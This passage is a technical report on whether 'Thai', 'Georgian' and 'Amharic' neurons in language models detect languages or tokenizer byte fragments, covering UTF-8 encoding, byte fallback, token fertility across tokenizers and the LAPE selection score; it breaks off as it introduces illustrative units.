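# Do "Thai", "Georgian" and "Amharic" neurons respond to a language or to tokenizer fragments?

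## How Thai, Georgian and Amharic text reaches a language model

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Many handle dozens of languages, and researchers report components inside them that activate mainly on one language, which they call, for example, Thai or Georgian neurons. These names are based on when a component activates, which doesn't establish what it responds to. Georgian text differs from English text in its vocabulary, grammar, letters, the bytes that store those letters, and the number of pieces a model receives for each word. Any of these differences could activate the component. The same is true of Thai and of Amharic, which is written in the Ethiopic script.

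A separate program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are strings from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step processes each token's vector separately. A feed-forward neuron produces one number per token, roughly a weighted sum of the vector's entries put through a simple function, and researchers count the neuron as active when that number is high enough. Some studies instead look at features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a few active features. Each feature is a direction in those activations. In this report, "unit" means either a single neuron or a single SAE feature.

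Suppose a unit is active on nearly every token of a Georgian newspaper article and on almost nothing in English or Spanish. A selection score such as LAPE (language activation probability entropy, which is low when a unit's activations fall in few languages) would pick it out as language-specific. Four explanations fit:

- The unit is a byte detector: the presence of a particular byte, or of a token that holds part of a character, accounts for its activation.
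- The unit is a fragment detector: its activation depends on a token's position in a word that the tokenizer has cut into several pieces, and Georgian words come in many pieces.
- The unit is a script detector: it responds to the Georgian alphabet, whatever language people write in it and however the tokenizer cuts it.
- The unit responds to the Georgian language, in any spelling.

To see why the first of these deserves a place on the list, one has to look at how computers store the three scripts.

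### Three bytes for every letter

Unicode, the standard that covers most of the world's writing systems, gives each character a number called a code point, usually written as U+ followed by hexadecimal (base 16) digits, where A to F stand for ten to fifteen. UTF-8 is the rule that turns code points into bytes of eight bits each. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which 98.5% of websites use UTF-8.

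The number of bytes UTF-8 uses for a character depends only on the size of its code point. The standard, *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003), assigns one byte to code points up to U+007F (English letters, digits, common punctuation), two to those up to U+07FF, three to those up to U+FFFF and four to the rest. Thai, Georgian and Ethiopic all lie in the three-byte range. UTF-8 encodes a letter in that range by splitting its code point, written as sixteen binary digits, into groups of four, six and six, then putting 1110 in front of the first group and 10 in front of each of the others. The first letter of each script comes out as follows.

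| Letter | Code point | Sixteen digits, cut 4 + 6 + 6 | With the markers added | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai ก | U+0E01 | 0000 111000 000001 | 11100000 10111000 10000001 | E0 B8 81 |
| Georgian ა | U+10D0 | 0001 000011 010000 | 11100001 10000011 10010000 | E1 83 90 |
| Ethiopic ሀ | U+1200 | 0001 001000 000000 | 11100001 10001000 10000000 | E1 88 80 |

The first byte of a multi-byte UTF-8 sequence is the lead byte, and its first bits give the sequence's length. The remaining bytes are continuation bytes, which always begin with the bits 10 and so range from 80 to BF in hexadecimal.

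The third byte holds only the last six bits of the code point, so each run of 64 neighbouring characters shares the same first two bytes, or prefix. Unicode places the letters of a script side by side, so all the letters of a small alphabet can share one prefix. OpenJDK's *Blocks-12.1.0.txt*, a copy of Unicode's list of blocks, lists most of the ranges in the next table, and the prefixes follow from the rule above.

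| Script | Code points | First two bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Devanagari (Hindi) | U+0900 to U+097F | E0 A4, E0 A5 |
| Thai | U+0E00 to U+0E7F | E0 B8, E0 B9 |
| Lao | U+0E80 to U+0EFF | E0 BA, E0 BB |
| Tibetan | U+0F00 to U+0FFF | E0 BC to E0 BF |
| Myanmar (Burmese) | U+1000 to U+109F | E1 80 to E1 82 |
| Georgian, modern letters | U+10D0 to U+10F0 | E1 83 |
| Ethiopic, basic block (Amharic) | U+1200 to U+137F | E1 88 to E1 8D |
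| Khmer | U+1780 to U+17FF | E1 9E, E1 9F |
| Georgian, all-caps letters | U+1C90 to U+1CBF | E1 B2 |
| Latin Extended Additional (some Vietnamese letters) | U+1E00 to U+1EFF | E1 B8 to E1 BB |

The lead byte alone is weak evidence of the language. Georgian and Amharic both use E1, as do Burmese, Khmer and the Vietnamese letters that carry two marks or a dot below. Thai shares E0 with Lao, Tibetan and most scripts of India, including those of Hindi, Tamil and Bengali. A unit that responded to E1 would be active on several languages with little else in common. *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* (Jang, Arnett and Blevins, 2026) points out that all scripts beyond the one-byte range draw on the same 64 continuation bytes, so these are even weaker evidence. The byte 83, which appears in every modern Georgian letter, is also the second byte of many Japanese katakana, and B8,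 which appears in Thai, is also the second byte of the Chinese character 中.

Every character whose first two bytes are E1 83 belongs to Unicode's Georgian block, and every letter of ordinary modern Georgian begins with those bytes. Ethiopic has no single two-byte prefix, because its basic block uses six. In አማርኛ, the Amharic word for the language, two characters begin with E1 8A and two with E1 88. Thai uses two prefixes. Its consonants and most of its vowels begin with E0 B8, while vowels written before a consonant, tone marks and digits begin with E0 B9.

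Georgian letters take three bytes each in UTF-8, so a tokenizer can split a letter into at most three tokens. *MYTE* (Limisiewicz, Blevins and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a fairer byte encoding, wrongly groups Georgian with Cyrillic and Armenian among the alphabets that usually take two bytes per character. Georgian begins at U+10A0, above the two-byte limit of U+07FF, and Jang and colleagues place it in the three-byte range with a single possible lead byte.

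### Byte fallback

Few current models work on raw bytes. Most use tokenizers that join frequent sequences into longer tokens, so byte fragments remain only where too few bytes have been joined to form a whole character. The two common tokenizer designs break up a rare script in different ways.

In the first design, the vocabulary consists of whole characters and strings of whole characters, plus 256 byte tokens, one for each possible byte. The tokenizer first tries to cover the text with ordinary tokens, then replaces any character missing from the vocabulary with the tokens for its bytes, a step called byte fallback. If the Georgian letter ა is missing, the model receives three tokens, E1, 83 and 90. If the letter is present, the model receives one token for it, or a longer token that joins it to its neighbours. Byte tokens never merge with one another, so this kind of vocabulary has no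 token for part of a character's byte sequence, such as E1 83. Firestone and colleagues illustrate byte fallback with Gemma 3, Google's open model family, and a letter that occurs in a single fifteenth-century Slavonic manuscript. The tokenizer splits that letter into three byte tokens but keeps the common letters around it whole.

Byte fallback can also be common in ordinary text. In *Bit-level BPE*, Moon, Hiraoka and Okazaki (2025) ran translation data through the tokenizer of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and found that single bytes made up 48.8% of the tokens in their Chinese data, 52% in Korean and 23.4% in Japanese. They did not measure Thai, Georgian or Amharic. The Chinese and Korean figures reflect scripts with thousands of characters, too many for a vocabulary of modest size to hold. Georgian has only 33 modern letters, which would take up little space in a vocabulary, but whether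 a given vocabulary includes them has to be checked.

When Georgian text falls back to bytes, the sequence is unusually repetitive. Jang and colleagues count six possible lead bytes for Chinese, four for Korean and one for Georgian. Modern Georgian also has only one possible second byte. Each letter therefore becomes E1, 83 and a third byte that varies, so two out of three tokens carry no information about which letter is meant. In a record of activations, a unit that is active on both E1 and 83 would look like one that is active for most of the text.

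### Byte-level BPE

The second design is byte-level byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE builds a vocabulary by repeatedly finding the pair of adjacent tokens that occurs most often in a training text and merging it into a new token everywhere it appears, until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. In the byte-level version, the initial tokens are the 256 possible bytes, and merges do not have to follow character boundaries.

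The Georgian name of Georgia, საქართველო (sakartvelo), shows what follows. It has ten letters and so thirty bytes:

E1 83 A1, E1 83 90, E1 83 A5, E1 83 90, E1 83 A0, E1 83 97, E1 83 95, E1 83 94, E1 83 9A, E1 83 9D

The word's thirty bytes form twenty-nine adjacent pairs. The pair E1 83 occurs ten times, once per letter. The pairs 83 90 and 90 E1 occur twice each because the letter ა occurs twice. In longer texts too, E1 83 must be more common than any other pair inside a Georgian letter, since every letter contains it, while a pair such as 83 90 occurs in only one letter. If the tokenizer's training text contains enough Georgian to produce any merges, E1 83 should be among the first of them. The word then takes twenty tokens: E1 83, A1, E1 83, 90, and so on. Later merges may turn the most common letters into single tokens, and still later ones may build syllables and words, but rare letters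 may never become single tokens.

For Georgian this is a prediction from arithmetic, but Firestone and colleagues observed it in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Sanskrit. They split the opening of the *Rigveda*, nine Unicode characters, with an OpenAI vocabulary called cl100k_base and got twelve tokens. Several of these contain only E0 A4, the first two bytes of a character, with the final byte in a separate token. Others cross a character boundary, such as E0 A5 8D E0 A4, which contains one whole sign and the first two of the next sign's three bytes. The vocabulary of Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, split no Cyrillic letters in a Serbian phrase. The two examples differ in vocabulary as well as script, so they do not isolate the effect of the extra byte. Firestone and colleagues only conjecture that characters with more bytes are more likely to be split.

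Their survey of tokenizers also affects which results can be compared. OpenAI's models since GPT-2, the Qwen models they list, OLMo and Llama 3 use byte-level vocabularies, while Llama 1 and 2, Mistral and Gemma 1 to 3 use byte fallback. A "Georgian neuron" in Llama 2 could in principle respond to the single byte 83, and one in Llama 3 to the token E1 83, so finding a "Georgian neuron" in both would not show that the two models had learned the same thing. No model in the survey comes in two versions that differ only in tokenizer, which would have allowed the cleanest comparison. Firestone and colleagues attribute this to the cost of training the same model twice.

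### Reasons a model might track bytes

There is some reason to think byte detectors are useful to models. Firestone and colleagues prove that any vocabulary containing tokens that are not valid UTF-8 can produce invalid output, and the single-byte tokens of the fallback design are enough to meet this condition. So the tokenizer does not guarantee that the byte after E1 and 83 will complete a letter. The model has to learn to produce one that does, and for that it needs some internal record of its position within the character.

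Small models learn byte order imperfectly. Moon and colleagues trained translation models of 65 million parameters with the Llama 2 tokenizer and tested each on 5,000 sentences. Invalid byte sequences appeared in 33 outputs for English to Chinese, 136 for English to Japanese and 1,522 for Japanese to Korean. These errors suggest that models have to learn byte order during training. They don't show that single neurons track it, since a model could spread that information over many neurons, and the results again don't cover Thai, Georgian or Amharic.

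An experiment by Jang and colleagues suggests that fragmentation need not stop a model from learning Georgian. They trained small models, of about 120 million parameters, on one language at a time and changed only the encoding of the script. For Georgian they compared whole characters with UTF-8 bytes and with finer divisions, down to eight two-bit pieces per letter. Sequence lengths differed by a factor of about seven, but the models predicted Georgian text about equally well, with no significant relation between compression and performance (r = -0.376, p = 0.405). Chinese and Korean models did better with more compact encodings. Jang and colleagues suggest that a single Georgian letter carries so little information that splitting it hardly matters. If so, a model trained on Georgian bytes can still learn the words, and a unit late in such a model may respond to Georgian vocabulary or grammar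 even though every token the model receives is a fragment. Heavy fragmentation makes byte detectors possible but doesn't rule out the language explanation. It is uncertain how far this applies to large multilingual models, where Jang and colleagues expect that encodings may behave differently.

### Fertility

Researchers measure how finely a tokenizer splits a language by fertility, the average number of tokens per word. The Georgian word საქართველო is thirty tokens if every byte is separate, twenty if only the bytes E1 83 have merged, ten if each letter is a token, and one if the vocabulary contains the whole word. Thai puts no spaces between words, so studies of Thai often count tokens per character instead, which is at most three. Amharic has fewer tokens per word than its bytes per character might suggest, because an Ethiopic character usually stands for a consonant and a vowel together.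 አማርኛ is at most twelve tokens, compared with thirty for the Georgian example.

Limisiewicz and colleagues use a related measure, parity, which is the length of a sentence divided by the length of its English translation. In raw UTF-8 bytes, parity averaged 2.33 for low-resource languages in non-Latin scripts, so even before tokenization, sentences in these languages are on average more than twice as long as their English translations.

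Fertility bears most directly on the fragment explanation, since a unit that responds to the fifth piece of a word has more chances to activate when words are split into ten pieces. It is a less reliable guide to whether a text contains byte tokens. A Georgian text averaging ten tokens per word may be split into whole letters, with no byte tokens, or it may keep frequent words whole and split rare ones into bytes. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the tokens themselves.

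### Where the explanations part

If a tokenizer leaves the bytes E1 83 as a token, a detector of that token also detects the Georgian script almost perfectly on an ordinary Georgian page. It detects the Georgian language almost perfectly too, since most text in the script is Georgian. A test to distinguish between token, script and language would have to use the few exceptions.

Georgian can be written with more than one set of bytes. It has a set of modern capitals called Mtavruli, which writers occasionally use for emphasis or titles, according to W3C's *Georgian Script Resources* (2024). The Unicode Consortium's code chart *Georgian Extended* (2025) lists these capitals at U+1C90 to U+1CBF, so in UTF-8 they begin with E1 B2, unlike the ordinary letters. The ordinary letters are also used to write Mingrelian, Svan and Laz, according to r12a, a website on writing systems, so the same bytes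 can appear in text in another language. People may also type Georgian in Latin letters on a foreign keyboard, which changes the script and the bytes but not the language.

| Text | Detector of E1 83 | Fragment detector | Script detector | Language detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Georgian | active | active where words are in pieces | active | active |
| Georgian in Mtavruli capitals | silent | active where words are in pieces | active | active |
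| Mingrelian in Georgian letters | active | active where words are in pieces | active | silent |
| Georgian in Latin letters | silent | active where words are in pieces | silent | active |
| A rare English word in many pieces | silent | active | silent | silent |

These cases are idealized. Mingrelian is related to Georgian, so a unit for Georgian word endings might partly respond to it. Mtavruli is so rare that a model may never have learned that its letters are Georgian, and then a true script detector would also fail to respond. A real unit can also mix two of the four kinds.

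The first column also depends on the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has a token for the whole letter ა, the model receives that token's ID instead of the bytes E1 83 90. Once a tokenizer has merged the bytes of every common Georgian letter, a unit that detects E1 83 would almost never activate on a Georgian page, so a unit that is active throughout the page needs one of the other explanations.

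## How finely current tokenizers split these scripts

A unit that detects bytes or fragments can look like a Georgian neuron only if the model's tokenizer splits Georgian text into such pieces. Researchers have compared token counts across languages since about 2019, mainly to measure cost and fairness. Their counts are the best available guide to which tokenizers do this, but the evidence is limited because most of the researchers did not record what each token contained.

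### Fertility and the cost of a language

In *Tokka-Bench* (2026), Gubler credits Judit Ács with introducing fertility in a 2019 comparison of tokenizers for BERT, an early Google language model. Meister reports in *TokEval* (2026) that in 2021 Phillip Rust and colleagues replaced a multilingual tokenizer with one built for a single language, and performance improved on nearly all tasks and languages. The tokenizer affected performance about as much as a language's share of the training data did.

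*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) summarises two 2023 papers on fairness. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the same content could take up to about fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. Orevaoghene Ahia and colleagues showed, across 22 languages, that when companies charge by the token, speakers of languages with more tokens per word pay more for the same service. *SeaLLMs* (2023), a paper introducing models for Southeast Asian languages, reported that a Thai sentence took 4.3 times as many tokens as its English equivalent. Khmer took 15.6 times as many with ChatGPT's tokenizer.

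The gap between Thai and English token counts now depends mostly on the tokenizer's vocabulary. *The Vocabulary Tax* (2026) compares 19 tokenizer families on the same sentences in both languages. GPT-2, Falcon and GPT-NeoX, whose vocabularies were built around English, need 4.6 to 8.3 times as many tokens for Thai as for English. OpenAI's newer o200k vocabulary needs 1.8 times as many, and the vocabularies of Gemma and XLM-R, a multilingual model from Meta, need 1.1 to 1.5 times as many.

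Gubler measured seven tokenizers on two megabytes of web text in each of 100 languages, counting tokens per word where a script has spaces, per character in Thai and per syllable in Tibetan. Gemma 3 used 0.37 tokens per Thai character, about an eighth of the maximum of three, so its average token covers about 2.7 characters. GPT-2 used 7.5 tokens per Hindi word. These two figures have different units, and Gubler warns against comparing languages with each other. It is safer to compare tokenizers on the same language.

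### What the tokens contain

Fertility does not show whether a text contains byte tokens, so *Efficiency Measured in English* (Pramod, 2026) counted them separately. The study tokenized 400 sentences per script, taken from a machine-translated corpus of Indian languages, with the tokenizer of TinyLlama, a small open model. The results also hold for Llama 2, which uses the same tokenizer. In the selected results below, the second column gives the share of the script's Unicode characters that have their own token, and the last gives single bytes as a share of all tokens.

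| Script | Characters in vocabulary | Tokens per word | Byte tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 50% | 1.34 | 0% |
| Devanagari (Hindi, Marathi, Nepali) | 30% | 6.67 | 9.6% |
| Tamil | 26% | 11.32 | 19.7% |
| Gurmukhi (Punjabi) | 5% | 11.57 | 81.7% |
| Malayalam | 28% | 11.79 | 18.1% |
| Odia | 0% | 18.02 | 93.6% |
| Kannada | 2% | 22.60 | 89.4% |

The vocabulary contains no Odia characters, so byte fallback should produce one token per byte. Odia words in the corpus average 18.1 bytes, and the tokenizer used an average of 18.02 tokens per word. The few tokens that are not bytes are spaces, digits and punctuation.

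The middle rows matter more for interpreting neuron studies. Tamil, Gurmukhi and Malayalam have nearly the same fertility, but bytes make up four fifths of the tokens in Gurmukhi and less than a fifth in the other two. So a "Punjabi neuron" in Llama 2 could easily be a byte detector. A "Tamil neuron" that is active on most Tamil tokens could not, but it could still be a fragment detector, because Llama 2 splits the average Tamil word into eleven tokens.

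Low fertility can also mislead. The multilingual version of BERT, mBERT, has no byte fallback, so it replaces any word it can't build from its vocabulary with a single "unknown" token. Pramod measured 1.10 tokens per word for mBERT on Odia, lower than its 1.32 on Latin script, but 87.9% of those Odia tokens were the unknown token. mBERT therefore has the best Odia fertility in the comparison even though the model receives almost none of the text. An "Odia neuron" in mBERT might then detect the unknown token, a possibility that the four explanations given earlier for a Georgian unit don't cover.

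Counting unknown tokens detects this failure in mBERT but not the one in Llama 2. Llama 2's tokenizer falls back to bytes for characters outside its vocabulary, so it produced no unknown tokens on any script, including Odia. Some tokenizers lose only a few characters. In *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) encoded text with thirteen tokenizers and then decoded it. The tokenizer for NLLB-200, Meta's translation model, dropped 0.20% of the characters in Nepali, including curly quotation marks and dashes.

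Meister defines two direct measures of how finely a tokenizer splits a script: the share of tokens that decode to complete characters, and the share of multi-byte characters whose bytes fall into more than one token. I found no published values of either for Thai, Georgian, Amharic or Tibetan in the tokenizers that neuron studies use.

Fukui's *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) is the broadest attempt to find out which scripts reach models as bytes. It sorts 281 writing systems by whether tokenizers reduce them to bytes. Fukui divided the number of tokens by the number of visible characters, counting a consonant and its vowel signs as one character, and used four tokenizers: o200k, Mistral v3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4. The ratios for the 169 scripts with measurable text formed two clusters that met at 3.52. Fukui classified a script as byte fallback if its ratio exceeded 3.5 in all four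 tokenizers. Another 99 scripts, over a third of the total, were classified as byte fallback without measurement because Unicode does not include them.

This threshold does not work well for Georgian or Amharic. It suits scripts that attach several signs to one consonant, since a visible character can then take six or nine bytes. For Georgian and Ethiopic letters, the ratio cannot exceed 3. Fukui also describes converting the ratios into multiples of the English value. If the threshold is in those units, it corresponds to roughly one token per letter, and a Georgian text split into whole letters would score near the threshold despite containing no byte tokens. The test does not distinguish letters from bytes in these two scripts on either reading.

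### Cuts made before merging begins

Tokenizers can also split words for a reason unrelated to bytes. Before byte-level BPE merges anything, a step called pre-tokenization uses a fixed rule to cut the text into chunks that roughly correspond to words. Merges never cross chunk boundaries.

Regmi and colleagues examined the rule that GPT-2 introduced, which treats a word as an unbroken run of Unicode letters. Many South and Southeast Asian scripts write vowels as marks attached to a consonant. Unicode does not class these marks as letters, so the rule cuts a word at each one. It splits the Nepali word नेपाली ("Nepali"), which has six characters including three vowel signs, into six chunks. Since each chunk needs at least one token, fertility (the number of tokens per word) cannot fall below the number of chunks per word, even with a larger vocabulary or more Nepali training text.

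To test this, Regmi and colleagues trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in whether the rule counted marks as part of a word. The letters-only version produced 4.78 tokens per Nepali word and the repaired version 1.58. When they raised the share of Nepali in the training text from 5% to 95%, fertility varied by 1.7% with the letters-only rule and by 33.9% with the repaired one. So high fertility does not always mean the tokenizer's designers had too little text in the language.

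Thai is the most affected of the 26 languages tested. The letters-only rule produces nine times as many chunks as the repaired rule, which raises the minimum from 4.1 to 37.4 tokens per hundred characters. In Tibetan the minimum rises only from 50.6 to 74.4, because Tibetan has a punctuation mark between syllables and both rules cut there. Regmi and colleagues did not test Georgian or Amharic, but the fault should not affect either, because Georgian vowels are ordinary letters and an Ethiopic character already includes its vowel.

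All these cuts fall between characters, so they don't produce byte tokens, but they do split words into more pieces, which matters for fragment detectors. Even the higher Thai floor is no more than the 0.37 tokens per character that Gubler measured for Gemma 3. Under GPT-2's version of the rule, Thai vowel signs and tone marks can never share a token with their consonants, so they recur as separate tokens throughout Thai text. A unit that responded to those tokens would look like a Thai neuron.

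Regmi and colleagues report that Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 use a letters-only rule, and *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) also attributes it to the Llama 3 and Qwen families. Of the 1,345 popular text-generation models on Hugging Face that Regmi and colleagues could classify, 63.3% use this rule. Mistral-Nemo uses the repaired rule, and Gemma 2 and BLOOM don't cut at letters.

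The floors for GPT-2's rule do not apply exactly to Llama 3. Its tokenizer uses 3.76 tokens per Nepali word, below the floor of 4.67. This is probably because newer versions of the rule let a chunk begin with one non-letter character, so a vowel sign can join the consonant that follows it. A Thai token in Llama 3 may then start with the vowel sign of the previous syllable.

A sound rule does not guarantee a good vocabulary either. Regmi and colleagues measured 3.17 tokens per word for Mistral-Nemo on Nepali. On the same collection of translated sentences, *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) measured 18.18 for the same tokenizer on Odia, close to one token per byte. Llama 3.1 uses 16.78 for Odia. Good coverage of one Indian script is therefore no evidence that a tokenizer covers another, let alone Georgian or Ethiopic.

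### Amharic

The best evidence that tokenizers split single characters into pieces is for Amharic. Somide ran eleven tokenizers on FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated sentences. English took about 1.2 tokens per word in all of them. Amharic took 11.94 in Mistral-Nemo, 11.91 in Llama 3.1, 9.84 in Aya Expanse (a multilingual model from Cohere) and 7.91 in BLOOM (an open multilingual model). Only the newest vocabularies used far fewer, with 3.74 in Llama 4 and 3.04 in Gemma 4.

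*EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025), a test of how well models handle characters, reports an average Amharic word length of 3.71 characters, measured on machine-translated children's stories. At three bytes per character, that is about eleven bytes per word. Somide's sentences have a different style and probably somewhat longer words, but a fertility near 12 tokens per word in Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Nemo is about what one token per byte would produce.

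Edman and colleagues also report an average of 7.69 tokens per Amharic word over the tokenizers of Aya Expanse, Gemma 2, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, or about 2.1 tokens per character. They write that most characters are split into bytes, and a lower limit on the share of partial-character tokens follows from their averages:

- A character takes one token if it is whole and at most three if it is split.
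- To reach an average of 2.07, at least 53% of characters must be split.
- The tokens of those split characters then make up at least 77% of all tokens.

If each word also adds one token for a space, the last figure falls to 58%. Either way, most of the tokens these five tokenizers produce for Amharic are partial characters. This is an average over tokenizers that differ, however, and Gemma 2's share could be well below the others'.

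In nine of Somide's eleven tokenizers, Amharic takes 1.08 to 1.09 times as many tokens per word as Tigrinya, a related language in the same script, although the number of tokens per word ranges from about 6 to 12. We would expect such a steady ratio if those tokenizers had hardly any Ethiopic words or syllable sequences in their vocabularies, because the token count would then follow word length. In Llama 4 and Gemma 4, Amharic takes fewer tokens than Tigrinya, presumably because their vocabularies contain pieces of Amharic words. Aya Expanse and BLOOM are among the nine. Their lower number of tokens per word probably comes from merging two of a character's three bytes, or from having whole tokens for the most common characters, rather than from coverage of Amharic words.

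*Amharic LLaMA and LLaVA* (2024) reports that Llama 2's tokenizer has no tokens for Amharic characters and encodes them as bytes, with some words taking ten or more tokens. The script itself doesn't require such fine splitting. XLM-R, whose vocabulary was designed for many languages, uses 2.07 tokens per Amharic word and 3.13 per Tigrinya word, according to *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026).

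In tests by Edman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 scored 96.3% at spelling out Amharic words, which requires grouping byte tokens into characters correctly. It was better at manipulating characters in Amharic than in English. They suspect that the model has learned too little Amharic for real words to interfere with the task. If they are right, it is more plausible that an "Amharic neuron" in that model responds to byte tokens, because the model has less knowledge of the language for a neuron to respond to. They tested only the model's answers, not its neurons.

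### Georgian and Tibetan

No count of tokens per Georgian word was found for any of the tokenizers that neuron studies use. The closest evidence found is in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (2025), which compares token boundaries with the boundaries between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. Recall is the share of morpheme boundaries at which the tokenizer also cuts. For Georgian, recall is 1.00 in Llama 2, 0.98 in Llama 3, 0.66 in BLOOM and 0.21 in Gemma 3.

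A tokenizer that cuts between all letters automatically scores 1.00 on recall, because it cuts at every morpheme boundary. This is a far more likely explanation for Llama 2's 1.00 on Georgian than cuts that follow the grammar, since Llama 2 also scores 1.00 on Greek, Hebrew and Hindi. Gemma 3 scores 0.21 on Georgian. It misses about four out of five morpheme boundaries, so many of its tokens must span several letters rather than one.

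The measure can't distinguish single-letter tokens from byte tokens, since both put a boundary after every letter. Llama 2 scores 1.00 on Hindi, yet Pramod found that only 9.6% of its tokens in Devanagari are bytes. Llama 2 could also keep most Georgian letters whole, or Georgian could resemble Odia.

*From English-Centric to Effective Bilingual* (2024) reports that an older Mistral vocabulary of 32,768 tokens lacks six letters of the Georgian alphabet and falls back to bytes for them. If all 33 letters were equally common and none merged with its neighbours, 27 letters would take one token each and six would take three, so 18 of every 45 tokens, or 40%, would be bytes. The true share is probably lower, because vocabularies usually omit the rarest letters. In a model with this vocabulary, a unit that detects the byte E1 or 83 would be active only at the missing letters in Georgian text. The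 result does not extend to Mistral-Nemo, which has a different and larger vocabulary.

The evidence for Tibetan is mostly qualitative. *Towards the Roof of the World* (2026), a survey of Tibetan language technology, cites a finding that an English sentence of 27 tokens takes 100 or more in Tibetan with multilingual tokenizers. *Tibetan Language and AI* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1's tokenizer fragments Tibetan syllables. *From Curated Data to Scalable Models* (2025) describes a Tibetan model based on Qwen2.5, whose developers judged the original splitting bad enough to train an additional vocabulary of 15,000 tokens. All three papers suggest heavy fragmentation, but not necessarily within characters, because a Tibetan syllable can contain several letters and vowel signs.

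### Thai, and the four scripts by tokenizer

*SambaLingo* (2024), which adapted Llama 2 to new languages, gives a fertility of about 4.8 tokens per word for Thai in the original model, and 1.1 after the developers added Thai vocabulary. A Thai word of four or five characters would take twelve to fifteen tokens if each byte were separate, so at 4.8 tokens most characters are probably whole. Llama 2 would then split Thai into many short pieces, much as it does Tamil, and less often into bytes. This inference depends on the assumed word length, and the fertility depends on how the developers divided the unspaced text into words.

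The table below gives figures for tokenizers that appear in neuron studies. The Thai figures come from *SambaLingo*, Gubler and *The Vocabulary Tax*, and the Amharic figures come from Somide. "Recall" is the share of morpheme boundaries at which the tokenizer cuts. A dash means that no published figure was found for that combination.

| Tokenizer | Thai | Georgian | Amharic | Tibetan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
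| Llama 2 | 4.8 tokens per word; mostly whole characters (inferred) | recall 1.00; letters or bytes | characters split into bytes; 10 or more tokens for some words | — |
| Llama 3 | —; letters-only rule affects vowel signs | recall 0.98; letters or bytes | 11.91 tokens per word; nearly all partial characters (inferred) | splits syllables; no figure |
| Gemma 2 | 1.1 to 1.5 times English (reported for "Gemma", version not stated) | — | — | — |
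| Gemma 3 | 0.37 tokens per character | recall 0.21; many tokens of several letters (inferred) | — | — |
| Mistral-Nemo | — | — | 11.94 tokens per word; nearly all partial characters (inferred) | — |
| Aya Expanse | — | — | 9.84 tokens per word; mostly partial characters (inferred) | — |
| BLOOM | — | recall 0.66 | 7.91 tokens per word; mostly partial characters (inferred) | — |

None of the table cells contains a measured percentage of partial-character tokens. Gemma 4 uses 3.04 tokens per Amharic word, and Gemma 3 might also use few because both vocabularies have about 262,000 entries, but those entries may differ.

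There is therefore strong reason to suspect that "Amharic neurons" in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral-Nemo detect bytes, and somewhat less reason to suspect this of those in Aya Expanse and BLOOM. The question is open for Georgian neurons in Llama 2 and Llama 3. There is little reason to suspect byte detection for Georgian and Thai neurons in Gemma 3, because a neuron that is active on most tokens of a page in either script must be responding mainly to tokens that hold whole characters.

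The explanation for a "Thai neuron" can change entirely with the model. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX receive several times as many tokens for Thai as for English, so both the byte and the fragment explanations need testing. In Llama 2, the fragment explanation is the more important one to test. In Gemma 3, the average token covers two or three Thai characters, so the script and the language are the main candidates. A study that pools Thai neurons from several models may be combining units with different causes, so any conclusion about them has to specify the tokenizer. The missing figures would be easy to obtain, because Pramod's method needs only the tokenizer and a sample of text, and takes minutes on a laptop.

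## How a selection score can mistake a byte detector for a language neuron

Researchers find language-specific units by running text in several languages through a model and scoring each unit from its activations. They keep the units whose scores are most uneven across languages. Most of these scores are averages over tokens, so how a tokenizer splits a language's text affects which units appear specific to that language.

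### LAPE step by step

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced LAPE, the entropy score that several later studies reuse. They applied it to Llama 2 and BLOOM, using 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each language. For every feed-forward neuron, the procedure is as follows:

1. For each language, measure the share of tokens on which the neuron's value is above zero.
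2. Divide each share by the sum of the shares over all the languages in the comparison (the panel). The results, q₁ to qₙ, add up to 1.
3. Compute their entropy, LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + qₙ ln qₙ), where a term with q = 0 counts as zero.
4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided that their share in at least one language exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all the shares from step 1.
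5. Assign each remaining neuron to every language in which its share exceeds the threshold.

Entropy measures how evenly the neuron's activity is spread across the languages. It is 0 when all the activity is in one language and ln n when all n languages have equal shares, so the maximum is 1.61 for five languages and 1.95 for seven.

The division in step 2 removes information about how often the neuron is active. A neuron that is active only on Georgian tokens has an entropy of 0, whether it is active on one in ten thousand of them or on all of them. The threshold in step 4 removes neurons that are rarely active. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 it was 0.515, so a neuron had to be active on more than half of the tokens in at least one language.

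The tokenizer affects step 1 because the share is calculated over tokens. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) explicitly restates LAPE as an average over all the tokens of a language's sentences. A neuron that recognises the words of one language might be active once per word, on the last piece. If the tokenizer uses 1.3 tokens per word, that neuron is active on 77% of tokens. At 12 tokens per word, about Llama 3.1's rate for Amharic, it is active on 8%. With a threshold of 0.515, such a neuron cannot qualify in a language with more than about 1.9 tokens per word, however reliably it recognises the words.

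Using the same number of tokens for each language also means using different amounts of text. 100 million tokens contain about 77 million words at 1.3 tokens per word, but about 8 million at 12.

### A detector of one byte

Three invented units show how the score treats byte and fragment detectors. They are illustrations, and their scores follow from the definitions above.

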